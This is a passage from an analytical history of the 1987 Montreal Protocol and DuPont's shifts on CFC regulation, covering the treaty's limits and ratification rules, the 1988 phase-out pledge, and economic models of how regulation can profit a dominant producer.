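On September 16, 1987, governments signed the Protocol, a compromise between the American target and the April draft. It requires each industrialized country to keep both its consumption and its production of five CFCs within a percentage of their 1986 levels. The limits apply to the five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so producers can choose the mix. The Protocol does not limit HCFC-22.

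| Twelve-month periods starting | Consumption limit | Production limit, including the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 110% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 90% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 65% |

Producers may use the extra allowance only to supply developing countries or to consolidate production between member countries. NRDC's David Doniger told the Los Angeles Times that the allowance made the real cut only 35%. That is correct for production if companies use the whole allowance, but industrialized countries must still halve their consumption.

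Members can cancel the final step to 50% by a two-thirds majority, if those in favor also account for two-thirds of the members' consumption. The Protocol freezes halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, a few years later than CFCs but does not cut them. Members must review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and can tighten them by a majority vote that binds all members.

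Developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms (about two-thirds of a pound) of these chemicals per person may delay compliance for ten years. The world average in 1986 was somewhat lower, at a little over half a pound, according to EPA figures in Ogden's *The Montreal Protocol* (1988). Americans were using almost three pounds each. The Soviet Union obtained permission to finish plants it had already begun.

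The treaty's limits were much tighter than DuPont's freeze but much looser than the 85% cut needed to stop CFCs from building up. Halving emissions would let the amount in the air grow to a little over three times its size, compared with nearly seven times under a freeze. Ogden reports that Sherwood Rowland expected atmospheric chlorine to rise from 3.5 to 5 parts per billion by the end of the century under the treaty.

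The EPA's Lee Thomas nevertheless said new research had convinced him that a 50% cut would maintain current ozone levels, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The 85% figure concerned chlorine, which could increase in the models of the time while total ozone stayed roughly level, because other gases offset some of the damage. Thomas's claim depended on those models, which had not predicted the Antarctic ozone hole.

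### Why joining depended on others joining

Under Article 16, the Protocol takes effect on January 1, 1989, provided that at least 11 countries representing at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption have ratified it. (Ogden incorrectly describes this threshold in terms of production.) Because the treaty bound no one until enough countries ratified, a government could ratify early without exposing its companies to the kind of domestic-only rule that had hurt DuPont in the 1970s.

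The treaty could take effect only if the countries ratifying it made up a set share of world consumption, so countries with more than the remaining share could block it by staying out. The draft that the Americans wanted to change had a 60% threshold, which meant that blocking the treaty took countries with more than 40% of consumption. The American proposal of 90% would have let countries with just over 10% block it. The final threshold was two-thirds, so blocking took more than one-third. The United States used about 28% of the world's CFCs and halons, by the EPA's 1986 estimates, and could not quite block the treaty alone. But without it, countries with about 93% of the remaining consumption would have had to ratify. In practice the treaty needed both the United States and most of Europe.

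Such a threshold removes the risk of going first, but it also allows everyone to wait. By August 1, 1988, only the United States and Mexico had ratified. The trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to hurry. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members must stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, members can no longer subtract exports to non-members from their own consumption, so a company's sales to those countries count against its home country's allowance. Members must also draw up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and those that do not object to the list must ban imports of these products from non-members. They must then consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, which could include electronics. A non-member can be exempted from these bans if the members find that it is meeting the limits anyway.

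The cost of staying out rises with each new member. Let *p* be the share of the world market that belongs to members, *V* the value of the trade a country would lose if every other country joined, and *K* the cost to that country of meeting the limits. Leaving aside any benefit to the ozone layer, it does better inside the treaty when

*pV* > *K*.

When *p* is small, only countries with a lot of trade at stake or cheap replacements have a reason to join. As they join, *p* rises, and countries with higher costs join too. The threshold meant that *p* would already be large when the restrictions began. The restrictions also discouraged producers from moving their plants to countries outside the treaty, since they would have lost most of their customers.

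The EC had a further incentive to bring in every member state. Its members may meet their consumption limits jointly, which lets CFCs move freely between them, but only if all of them join the Protocol.

### How much DuPont's change mattered

The sequence of events supports a more limited role for business in the Protocol than the leading one many accounts still give it. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case, credits "public–private engagement" with the solution. But DuPont did not write the American position, since the government asked for nearly the opposite of what the company wanted on the pace of reductions. DuPont also did not win over its foreign rivals. Its announcement made them more suspicious, and their January 1987 position still allowed for growth. France signed the treaty although Atochem had opposed it to the end, so a government could evidently go ahead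 without its own producer's consent.

Haas gives the central role to a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials who collected evidence and passed it to governments and manufacturers. In his account, their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the situation for everyone else. On this view, DuPont mattered mainly as a channel for the network's influence. The company's own scientific review in 1986 fits that description well.

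The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the network. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching chart of Haas's account, lists Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, alongside Rowland and Molina. If the officials who made American policy count as members, then the network shaped American policy almost by definition. The theory better explains why the Americans wanted strong controls than why they prevailed over officials who did not want them.

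Benedick calls science the "indispensable element", but his own evidence shows that it left a lot open. He says the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least 20 years at existing emission levels, and that most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly. European governments took part in the same international assessment but drew a different conclusion from it for most of the negotiations. Benedick describes in most detail how the United States pressed reluctant governments. He has an interest in that version, but the outcome supports it, because a 50% cut is much closer to what Washington wanted than to anything the EC or the producers had offered at the start of the year.

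The threat of American law made this pressure much stronger. At a congressional hearing in May 1987, Benedick agreed that Senator Chafee's bills on CFCs had helped him in the negotiations. Ogden argues that the EPA could also have restricted imports of goods made with CFCs and allowed access to the American market only for countries that adopted similar controls. If foreign exporters took that possibility seriously, an American rule was a problem for them as well as for DuPont.

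The threat also explains more of the sequence of events than DuPont's statement does. It gave the administration a reason to want a treaty, gave American companies a reason not to obstruct one, and accounts for part of DuPont's own reversal. Once governments had signed, the EPA did what DuPont had asked for in 1986 and let the domestic rule follow the international one. Its December 1987 proposal copied the treaty's schedule and would take effect only if the treaty did. Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, was pleased that the agency had "stuck closely to the international accord". Ogden thought the condition was illegal because the Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect the public whether or not other countries acted.

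### Without DuPont's reversal

DuPont's reversal probably made its largest difference in May 1987. If the company and the Alliance had still been fighting all limits, the officials who attacked the American position would have had the support of some 500 companies, with plants and jobs in many congressional districts. Reagan might have settled for a freeze, or for the 20% cut already in the April draft, and the Europeans would have had little reason to go further.

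Even so, some binding limit was likely. The court's timetable for the EPA would still have applied. Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted international controls well before DuPont did, and West Germany was moving the same way for its own reasons. About two weeks after the signing, scientists reported high levels of chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet, which would have restarted any stalled talks. The most plausible alternative is a weaker treaty, or one signed a year or two later, with an American domestic rule already in place. This judgment is speculative, and the May dispute is the part most open to doubt.

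A hostile DuPont could have done more damage after the signing. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programs to find substitutes. They depended on the CFC producers to develop substitutes and to say how soon they would be ready.

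## DuPont's March 1988 promise to stop making CFCs

DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol while still denying that the evidence justified any cut in CFC production. On February 22, 1988, Senators Robert Stafford of Vermont, Max Baucus of Montana and Dave Durenberger of Minnesota asked the company to honor its mid-1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he repeated the promise but wrote that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

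Twenty days later he wrote to the senators again to say that DuPont would stop making CFCs altogether. Between the two letters the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, and a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the United States and Europe.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

NASA formed the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 with other American and United Nations agencies to check whether ozone was disappearing worldwide at about 1% a year, as researchers had reported the year before from satellite data. More than 100 scientists took part. They reanalyzed nearly all the existing measurements instead of summarizing published papers.

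The satellite claim was wrong because a plate inside the instruments had deteriorated in orbit, and the earlier researchers had made incorrect assumptions about how fast. Ground stations gave a smaller but more reliable estimate of the loss. After allowing for the solar cycle and a natural cycle in the winds, the Ozone Trends Panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3–6.2%, while most models had predicted only 0.8–2.0%.

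The panel said the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to gases from human activity, mainly CFCs. It was much more confident about Antarctica, where more than half the ozone was now disappearing each spring. The weight of evidence there strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible.

In 1986 Glas had defended current emissions by arguing that measurements showed no lasting ozone loss and models predicted none soon. The panel had now found a loss larger than the models had predicted. DuPont could not easily dismiss the result, because the panel's only member from industry was Mack McFarland, who had helped carry out the company's 1986 review. Sherwood Rowland, whose theory DuPont had disputed since 1974, was also a member.

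### The decision inside DuPont

The panel released its summary on March 15. Maxwell and Briscoe report that McFarland and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont cut CFC production. They told Glas's division that the stratosphere would recover only if production nearly stopped. Senior management accepted the recommendation in less than a week.

On March 24 DuPont announced "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs, but it gave no end date. The Los Angeles Times reported DuPont's calculation that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if governments completed the Montreal cuts in five years instead of ten. The company's scientists could have made much the same calculation in 1986, but new evidence had since shown that the damage had already begun.

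Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, urged his colleagues to move quickly. He argued that if DuPont did nothing, other producers would publicly withdraw from the CFC business before it did. He wanted DuPont, the largest producer, to announce first and receive most of the credit.

DuPont also had a reputation to repair. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, reports that the company's representatives told scientists in the early 1980s that the CFC market was "mature" and would not grow. Robert Watson, who later chaired the Ozone Trends Panel, believed them at first but came to regard the claim as a lie. DuPont officials insisted that they did not know until 1986 that the market would grow.

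DuPont described its 1988 decision as purely scientific. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress in 1990 that "not one time that week" had anyone discussed how it would affect the business's finances. Heckert recalled that when hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act."

Bedsole's statement may be literally true, but it proves little. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the 1988 decision only sped up a transition that had begun in 1986. They also report that DuPont officials expected the panel's findings to bring stricter rules sooner, and knew that customers would take the announcement as a signal to hurry their own plans. Malloy's argument was about DuPont's standing against its competitors. These were all business considerations, even if nobody calculated what they were worth.

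DuPont also faced pressure from Congress. Baucus had scheduled hearings for the following week, and a pending bill would have required the United States to go beyond the Montreal cuts. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them. But when they visited several senators on March 24 to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

Falkner argues that the panel's findings did not force DuPont's choice, because the panel neither proved that CFCs had caused the northern losses nor recommended a particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise. He is right that DuPont had other options, though he understates how strong the Antarctic evidence was. The panel's report explains why DuPont changed its position that month, but DuPont's expectation of tighter rules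 and its wish to be first better explain why it went straight to a full phase-out.

Heckert's refusal on March 4 is harder to explain. The panel would publish its findings 11 days later, and McFarland very likely knew roughly what they were. If he had told Heckert, then Heckert was defending a position he had reason to think would soon collapse. If he had not, perhaps because the findings were confidential, DuPont answered three senators on ozone science without drawing on what its own expert knew. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say which happened.

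### Rivals, customers and toxicity tests

Environmentalists and officials welcomed the announcement. NRDC's Doniger said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." The EPA's Thomas called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be ready soon. Britain's ICI was less impressed, and its spokesman Mike Harris said it had been "quite clear" that CFCs would eventually disappear.

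The companies that used CFCs had more reason to worry, since they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that American factories had put CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made the previous year. Congress had also just required appliances to use less energy, and manufacturers had planned to comply by using better CFC-based insulation. Carmakers said that they could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out, but that a quick one would cause problems for owners of older cars.

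DuPont could not promise these customers a replacement. It was relying heavily on HFC-134a, a chlorine-free compound, to replace the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Steed thought the compound looked good but said there were no guarantees. DuPont had recently found in safety tests that a promising new solvent for the electronics industry was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Health and environmental testing of the refrigerants would take at least five years.

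The producers therefore shared the testing. In late 1987 and early 1988, according to Falkner, they set up two joint programs, one to test the new compounds for toxicity and another to study their environmental effects. The founding members included 13 CFC producers from around the world. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reports that eight companies, including DuPont, agreed to share results for one candidate, HCFC-141b. The tests would cost $2–3 million, and the companies hoped to finish in five years instead of six or seven.

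Cooperating on safety made sense because no producer could sell a compound that failed the tests, and each would otherwise have paid for the same animal studies. The companies still competed to develop manufacturing processes, and they started that work before they knew which compounds were safe. By late 1995 all 17 major refrigerant producers were sponsoring the toxicity program, and its work was nearly complete, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*.

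Some customers moved faster than DuPont. After the panel reported, American food packaging makers agreed with environmental groups to give up CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* describes their replacement as a compound with a hydrogen atom in place of one chlorine atom, which reduced the potential for ozone damage by 95%. DuPont and Allied already sold it. Switching was harder for refrigeration companies. In August 1988 Joseph McGuire, of the Air Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, still hoped that governments would not tighten the Montreal Protocol, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. He warned that a halt by 2000 would leave existing equipment without supplies, though he suspected that other companies would keep making CFCs to fill the gap.

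### From DuPont's promise to the London agreement

By August 1988, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal had also said they would leave the CFC business, without saying when. Their announcements make Malloy's fear of being overtaken look reasonable, although both companies may have been following DuPont. By then DuPont had added a date to its own promise. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas committed the company to a total phase-out by the turn of the century. He also urged governments to ratify the treaty faster and to begin the scientific review that could lead to stricter limits.

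The EPA followed DuPont six months later, in September 1988, when Thomas called for a complete phase-out for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). A year earlier he had maintained that a 50% cut would be enough.

In Europe, the decisive change came from West Germany. Hoechst, the country's largest CFC producer, backed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% reduction. Greenpeace had been campaigning against the company for a year. In April 1989 Hoechst and Solvay, Germany's only other producer, set 1995 as their target and asked their government to press for the same cuts across Europe. Like DuPont, Hoechst could afford this because CFCs made up only about 0.5% of its turnover.

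The German government then proposed a 1995 deadline for the whole European Community. Britain, France and Spain held out for 2000, and the Community settled on that date for its ban. The next day, President George H. W. Bush said the United States would also phase out CFCs by 2000, "provided that safe substitutes are available." Later in 1989, the treaty's members met in Helsinki and issued a nonbinding declaration.

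In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Developing countries had objected that they would have to pay for new technology even though industrialized countries used more than 80% of CFCs. The industrialized countries agreed to set up a fund to help them and promised easier access to the replacements, but refused to make companies license their technology. This refusal protected DuPont and the other large producers.

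Falkner calls DuPont's 1988 announcement the key event in the move from reducing CFCs to phasing them out. The order of events supports him for the United States, where the EPA adopted DuPont's goal within months. His evidence is weaker for Europe, because the parliamentary commission and the environmental campaign put direct pressure on Hoechst. European spray-can makers also switched to other propellants, and by 1989 most European countries were on course to cut CFC use in aerosols by 90% by the end of 1990. Governments could therefore promise a phase-out when the easiest part was nearly finished. DuPont probably contributed mainly by weakening the claim that CFCs were irreplaceable.

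### Production into 1995

In 1991, after London, DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to bring the American deadline forward. That October the company moved its own end date for CFCs to 1996, after United Nations agencies reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. In February 1992 Bush announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995. The EPA records that the treaty's members adopted the same deadline that November.

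In March 1993 DuPont went further and promised to stop by the end of 1994, but it did not keep that promise. Roberts (1994) reported in the trade paper Supermarket News that DuPont would continue production through 1995 at the Clinton administration's request. The EPA was allowing it to make up to 84 million pounds, but the company said it would make only enough to fill customers' orders. Glas, by then a vice president, said DuPont had not made the decision lightly.

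Smith, in her study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, considers the continued production a breach of the 1975 pledge. DuPont had promised Congress that it would stop if CFCs threatened health, she argues, but it kept selling them for years after accepting that they did. She sees this as evidence that DuPont put its shareholders first. She also notes that, by the company's own account, ending production would have had no meaningful effect on its financial results. DuPont answered that society still needed the chemicals and that ignoring the wishes of governments and users would be irresponsible.

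Smith is right about the wording of DuPont's pledge to stop, which made no exception for customers who still needed supplies. Hoechst's exit in 1994 also shows that a large producer could stop earlier, but Hoechst served different customers. Many German households were by then buying refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, while American cars and supermarkets still depended on CFCs.

DuPont's defense is stronger for 1995 than for earlier years. The EPA had asked it to keep making CFCs that year, a request that Bob Bittner, an engineer at the supermarket chain Giant Food, compared to throwing a moving car into reverse. DuPont had already spent more than $500 million on alternatives that would have sold better if CFCs had run out, so it would have had little reason to volunteer for the extra year if it were trying to protect its profits.

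DuPont had no such special request to rely on between 1988 and 1993. If it had stopped on its own in 1988, other producers could have replaced some of its output, as McGuire expected. But its rivals had less room to expand after the Montreal limits took effect in July 1989. An early exit would then have reduced total CFC production, unless DuPont had passed its production rights to someone else. It would also have left customers short of refrigerant before substitutes were on sale.

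The extra year did far less damage than the earlier delay. Linden reports that companies around the world made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988. DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its share would have been nearly 5 billion pounds, more than 50 times the most it could make in 1995.

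## When limits on a product pay its largest producer

DuPont attributed both of its reversals, in 1986 and 1988, to science. But a legal limit on CFCs could also have made the company money, and by 1986 economists had largely explained how. A rule can raise a product's price by making it scarce, burden a firm's competitors more than the firm itself, or push customers toward a more expensive replacement that the firm sells. The extra profit a firm earns because a rule restricts supply or shuts out competitors is called a regulatory rent. The source of the rent affects which rule a firm should want and how early it should ask for it.

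### Profits from scarcity

In 1975 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to explain why governments usually limit pollution directly, though most economists prefer a tax. According to *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe's comment on their paper, they argued that regulated firms prefer limits on quantity and can press politicians for them. A tax and a cap can raise the price of a product by the same amount, but the government collects the increase under a tax, while producers keep it under a cap. A cap also makes it hard for new firms to enter.

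A simple model shows how much a cap could be worth. Suppose competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, *c*, and the price customers will pay falls in a straight line from *a* as sales rise. If a cap allows producers to sell only a fraction *k* of what they sold before, the price rises to

*c* + (1 − *k*)(*a* − *c*),

and the industry's profit is proportional to *k*(1 − *k*). Profit is zero when *k* is 1, highest when *k* is one-half, and zero again under a complete ban. On these assumptions the 50% cut that governments agreed in Montreal is what a cartel would have chosen. A producer interested only in scarcity profits should therefore support a cut but oppose a phase-out.

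A freeze at current output brings no such profit at first, because customers can still buy as much as they want. It becomes profitable if demand grows. If demand grew 5% a year, the frozen output would meet only half of it after about 14 years.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, cites a 1983 estimate by Shapiro and Warhit that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500–1,000%, depending on the compound. Such a large increase from a freeze is plausible only after years of growth in demand. Dugoua adds that users could make the early cuts cheaply by recovering CFCs and using them more efficiently, so a cap would have created little scarcity in its first years.

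The profit also depends on who receives the right to produce. Hanley (2010), in *The Effects of Rent Seeking*, notes that firms compete over how the government first hands out pollution permits because the permits are valuable. If the government gives them away in proportion to past output, the largest producer gets the most. Congress reduced this benefit in 1990 with a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which Maxwell and Briscoe say captured some of the revenue DuPont would have gained from restricted supply. This moved American policy toward taxation, which Buchanan and Tullock expected firms to resist.

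A government's choice of a cap over a tax is not in itself evidence that industry wanted a cap. Yohe points to research on regulation under uncertainty that found economists' general preference for taxes was not entirely well-founded. CFCs are a good example of why a cap can be preferable, since it limits how much chlorine reaches the atmosphere, while the effect of a tax depends on how customers respond.

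### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes an industry with one dominant firm and small competitors. Each small firm takes the market price as given and increases output until another unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more.

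Raising rivals' costs can be profitable for a dominant firm even if no competitor goes out of business. It also avoids the early losses of predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Let ΔAC be the increase in that average cost and ΔMC the increase in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit. Let σ be the dominant firm's market share, ε the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and ε*ₛ* the percentage by which the small firms expand. Salop and Scheffman's condition can be rearranged as

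ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε*ₛ*)].

DuPont had roughly half the US market. If a dominant firm has that share, ε*ₛ* is 1, and customers barely react to price, with ε at 0.1, the firm gains as long as its costs rise by less than 83% as much as its rivals' costs. If ε is 1, its costs must rise by less than a third as much. These elasticities are illustrative, but they show why it mattered that refrigerator makers could not easily do without CFCs.

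The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* uses DuPont as its example of a company that encouraged regulation to raise rivals' costs. Another Cato Institute article calls the theory of raising rivals' costs no more valid than the widely discarded stories about predatory pricing. The theory is easier to defend when a law raises the costs, because competitors cannot escape a law by switching suppliers.

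It is less clear which of DuPont's rivals a worldwide limit would have hurt. Making the new chemicals required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers able to benefit. But one of these was Britain's ICI, which was also investing heavily in substitutes. Each large company planned to specialize in certain compounds, which would limit competition among them. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, and the Montreal Protocol gave many of those countries ten more years to comply.

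A domestic-only rule would have put DuPont at a disadvantage, so the company had a reason to insist on worldwide rules even if it never expected to gain an advantage from them.

Salop and Scheffman conclude that a strategy of raising costs and prices without increasing demand makes society worse off, but they count only the gains and losses of customers and producers. A CFC rule also protects people who never buy a refrigerator, so it could enrich DuPont and still be worth having.

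### Creating a market for a substitute

A complete ban ends scarcity profits, but a producer that also sells the replacement can still gain. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. No customer would have paid that while CFCs were still available. Heckert, DuPont's chairman, later wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

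If a rule eliminated CFCs, many customers could absorb the higher price of substitutes, because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If it made up 1% of the price, a substitute costing five times as much would add 4%, and one costing ten times as much would add 9%. At 0.5%, the increases would be 2% and 4.5%. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the smaller increases, and every manufacturer would face much the same increase. Manufacturers worried more about the cost of redesigning compressors and replacing existing equipment.

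A much higher price does not guarantee a higher profit. DuPont's CFC sales of $600 million a year, at the 3% after-tax margin of the early 1980s, would have earned about $18 million. If its substitutes sold for five times as much but in a third of the volume, they would bring in $1 billion a year. DuPont eventually spent more than $500 million on alternatives, and a 10% annual return on that investment would take the first $50 million of each year's profit. To also match the old $18 million, the new business would have to earn nearly 7% on its sales, more than double the old margin. That margin was plausible for a specialty chemical with few producers, but it was hardly certain in 1986, when the safety tests had not yet been done.

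DuPont also risked losing customers to other technologies. It expected the makers of aerosols and some foams to leave fluorocarbons altogether, and recycling to meet much of the demand for servicing old equipment. But electronics companies did not wait for DuPont to develop a replacement for CFC-113. They switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, faster than DuPont had expected. Maxwell and Briscoe say this undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

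Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that environmental regulation works best when it brings tangible benefits to the firms it regulates. They call such cases Stiglerian, after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. The regulated firms lobby for the rule, its costs are widely spread, and it tends to be stable. They contrast these with Olsonian cases, in which many people each gain a little and the regulated firms have reason to resist. The name refers to Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large ones.

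CFC producers came close to fitting Stigler's description once they had substitutes to sell. Their customers fit it less well, because supermarkets and building owners had expensive equipment that needed CFCs. A slow timetable reduced these customers' costs by letting them replace the equipment as it wore out.

### Why a firm might hide a substitute

A firm that shows it can make a substitute may bring a stricter rule on itself. Puller (2006) models this in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. A regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much research to do, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms compete for customers. Research lowers the cost of complying, but it also encourages the regulator to tighten the standard, which Puller calls the ratchet effect.

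In his numerical example, a monopolist does no research, and the regulator requires only a 77% cut in pollution per unit. If the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, it would require a 90% cut, and the firm would do some research. With two equal competitors, both do research even without that commitment, and the standard reaches 97%. If either held back, the other could move ahead and gain from a stricter rule that raised its competitor's costs. This incentive depends on each firm keeping its results private. When at least 80% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, both stop doing research.

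Puller warns that his results are sensitive to his assumptions, and he does not test them on real companies. The ratchet effect still fits what happened after the industry conceded that it could have substitutes ready in about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe write that this concession greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out, and the EPA then pressed for a much faster phase-out than DuPont wanted.

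Puller also suggests that DuPont tried to gain an advantage by promising to stop making CFCs a year early. But the company made that promise in 1993 (Puller says 1994), so the promise cannot explain its change of position in 1986.

### Allies with different motives

Firms that profit from a rule rarely campaign for it on those grounds. When the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he expected to teach the regulators about costs. He found that many already understood economics, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their competition is closed. The Baptists supply the public argument,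 and both groups gain.

Yandle thought regulators had their own reasons to go along. A simple rule that applies to everyone is easier to enforce, leaves less room for mistakes, and seems fair. He also expected such rules to last, because the groups that had made political sacrifices to get them would defend them.

Maxwell and Briscoe describe a similar coalition of "the green and the greedy" behind the CFC limits. The comparison is useful, but bootleggers and Baptists both want the bars shut on Sunday, whereas the environmental groups wanted deep and immediate cuts and DuPont wanted a freeze. DuPont also opposed the environmentalists at first, and accepted regulation partly because one of their lawsuits had made it likely. Yandle's theory fits better after 1988, when DuPont supported a phase-out and was investing in products that depended on it.

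The theory also makes it too easy to see bootleggers everywhere, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Yandle later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Showing that profit led a company to support a rule requires evidence that the company expected the profit at the time and would otherwise have acted differently.

### A worked example

Whether the largest producer gains by supporting limits depends on what it expects to happen if it resists. The figures below, invented for illustration, show its profit under each outcome.

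| Outcome | Leader's profit |
|---|---:|
| No rule | 3 |
| Domestic-only rule | 0 |
| Worldwide rule, profitable substitute | 15 |
| Worldwide rule, barely profitable substitute | 1 |

Suppose that supporting regulation secures the worldwide rule, and that resisting leads to a domestic-only rule with probability *p* and to no rule otherwise. The leader can then expect to earn 3(1 − *p*) by resisting.

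With a highly profitable substitute, support earns 15 and resistance at most 3. The leader should support the worldwide rule even if nobody is threatening it with regulation. With the barely profitable substitute, support earns only 1, and it pays when

3(1 − *p*) < 1,

or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. The leader would rather have no rule at all, but it supports a worldwide one because a domestic-only rule has become likely. Threat alone can therefore produce support, and the company may look just as enthusiastic in public as one that expects to make a fortune.

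The two explanations differ on timing. A company that knows it will gain 15 has no reason to wait for a threat. DuPont had several possible replacements for CFCs on paper by 1980. If it had known then that they would be very profitable under a worldwide limit, it would have had reason to support one. Instead it resisted the EPA's proposal and stopped funding research on the replacements.

There is an objection to this test. The EPA's 1980 proposal was for a domestic freeze, and supporting it might have left DuPont with exactly the rule it feared. Let *q* be the probability that the leader's support produces a worldwide rule, with a domestic-only rule following otherwise. If *W* is its profit under the worldwide rule, support now pays when

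*qW* > 3(1 − *p*).

If there is no threat and *W* is 15, *q* must exceed one in five. DuPont could reasonably have estimated *q* to be lower than that in 1980, when the European Community had accepted only weak limits.

This can account for DuPont's opposition to the American freeze, but not for its conduct over the next five years. Governments were negotiating over CFCs from 1982, and DuPont could have pressed them for worldwide limits without first endorsing a domestic rule. A company expecting a large gain would have tried to raise *q*, but DuPont said only that any controls should be international.

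By the summer of 1986 the threat of strict domestic rules was much greater. Suppose this put *p* at 90%. Resistance would then be worth only 0.3, and with a *W* of 1, support would be worth more than that if the chance of getting a worldwide rule was above 30%. The formal treaty negotiations about to begin made that chance much higher than in 1980. On these numbers, DuPont's change of position can be explained without a breakthrough in substitutes.

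A leader also has options short of either supporting a law or fighting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show that firms can head off legislation by restraining themselves, if consumers find it costly to organize politically. Self-restraint lowers *p* without a binding rule. By 1986 it was no longer promising for DuPont, because a court had already set a date for the EPA's decision. Governments can also use the threat of regulation deliberately. According to *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, they sometimes do best by making regulation likely but not certain, because the threat encourages firms to develop cleaner technology.

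### How a rival responds

The leader's decision changes the incentives for other producers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second firm with weaker research earns 3 if there is no worldwide rule. If there is one, the firm earns 2 with its own substitute and nothing without one. Developing the substitute costs 1, and the firm must decide whether to develop it before knowing whether the rule will come.

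If *r* is the probability of a worldwide rule, research raises the weaker firm's expected earnings by 2*r* and costs 1, so it pays when *r* is greater than one-half. A stronger firm that could earn 5 from its substitute would start research when *r* passed one-fifth. If the leader's support raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.7, the weaker firm, which had been waiting, begins research.

Once the firm has paid for the research, it has less reason to fight the rule. A worldwide limit would have cut its profit from 3 to 0 before the research, but now cuts it from 3 to 2. The firm still prefers no rule, and will probably ask for a looser or later one, much as the European producers did in January 1987.

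But the leader's support, even as it makes regulation more likely, can also harden other producers' opposition if it convinces them that the leader has a much better substitute and will take most of the new market. If the second firm now expects to earn only 1.2 from its own substitute, research is profitable only when *r* is above 83%. The firm will not start research at 70%, and it will go on opposing a worldwide rule, which would still cost it everything.

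Customers can offset this effect. Once the largest producer accepts a limit, some customers will worry about future supplies and start looking for alternatives to CFCs, whatever the other producers say. The second firm's profit without a rule might then fall from 3 to 2, the same as it would earn under the rule with its own substitute. If it had already done the research on that substitute, it would gain nothing by fighting the rule. The treaty's trade restrictions made staying outside the treaty even less attractive.

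## Whether substitutes explain DuPont's change of position

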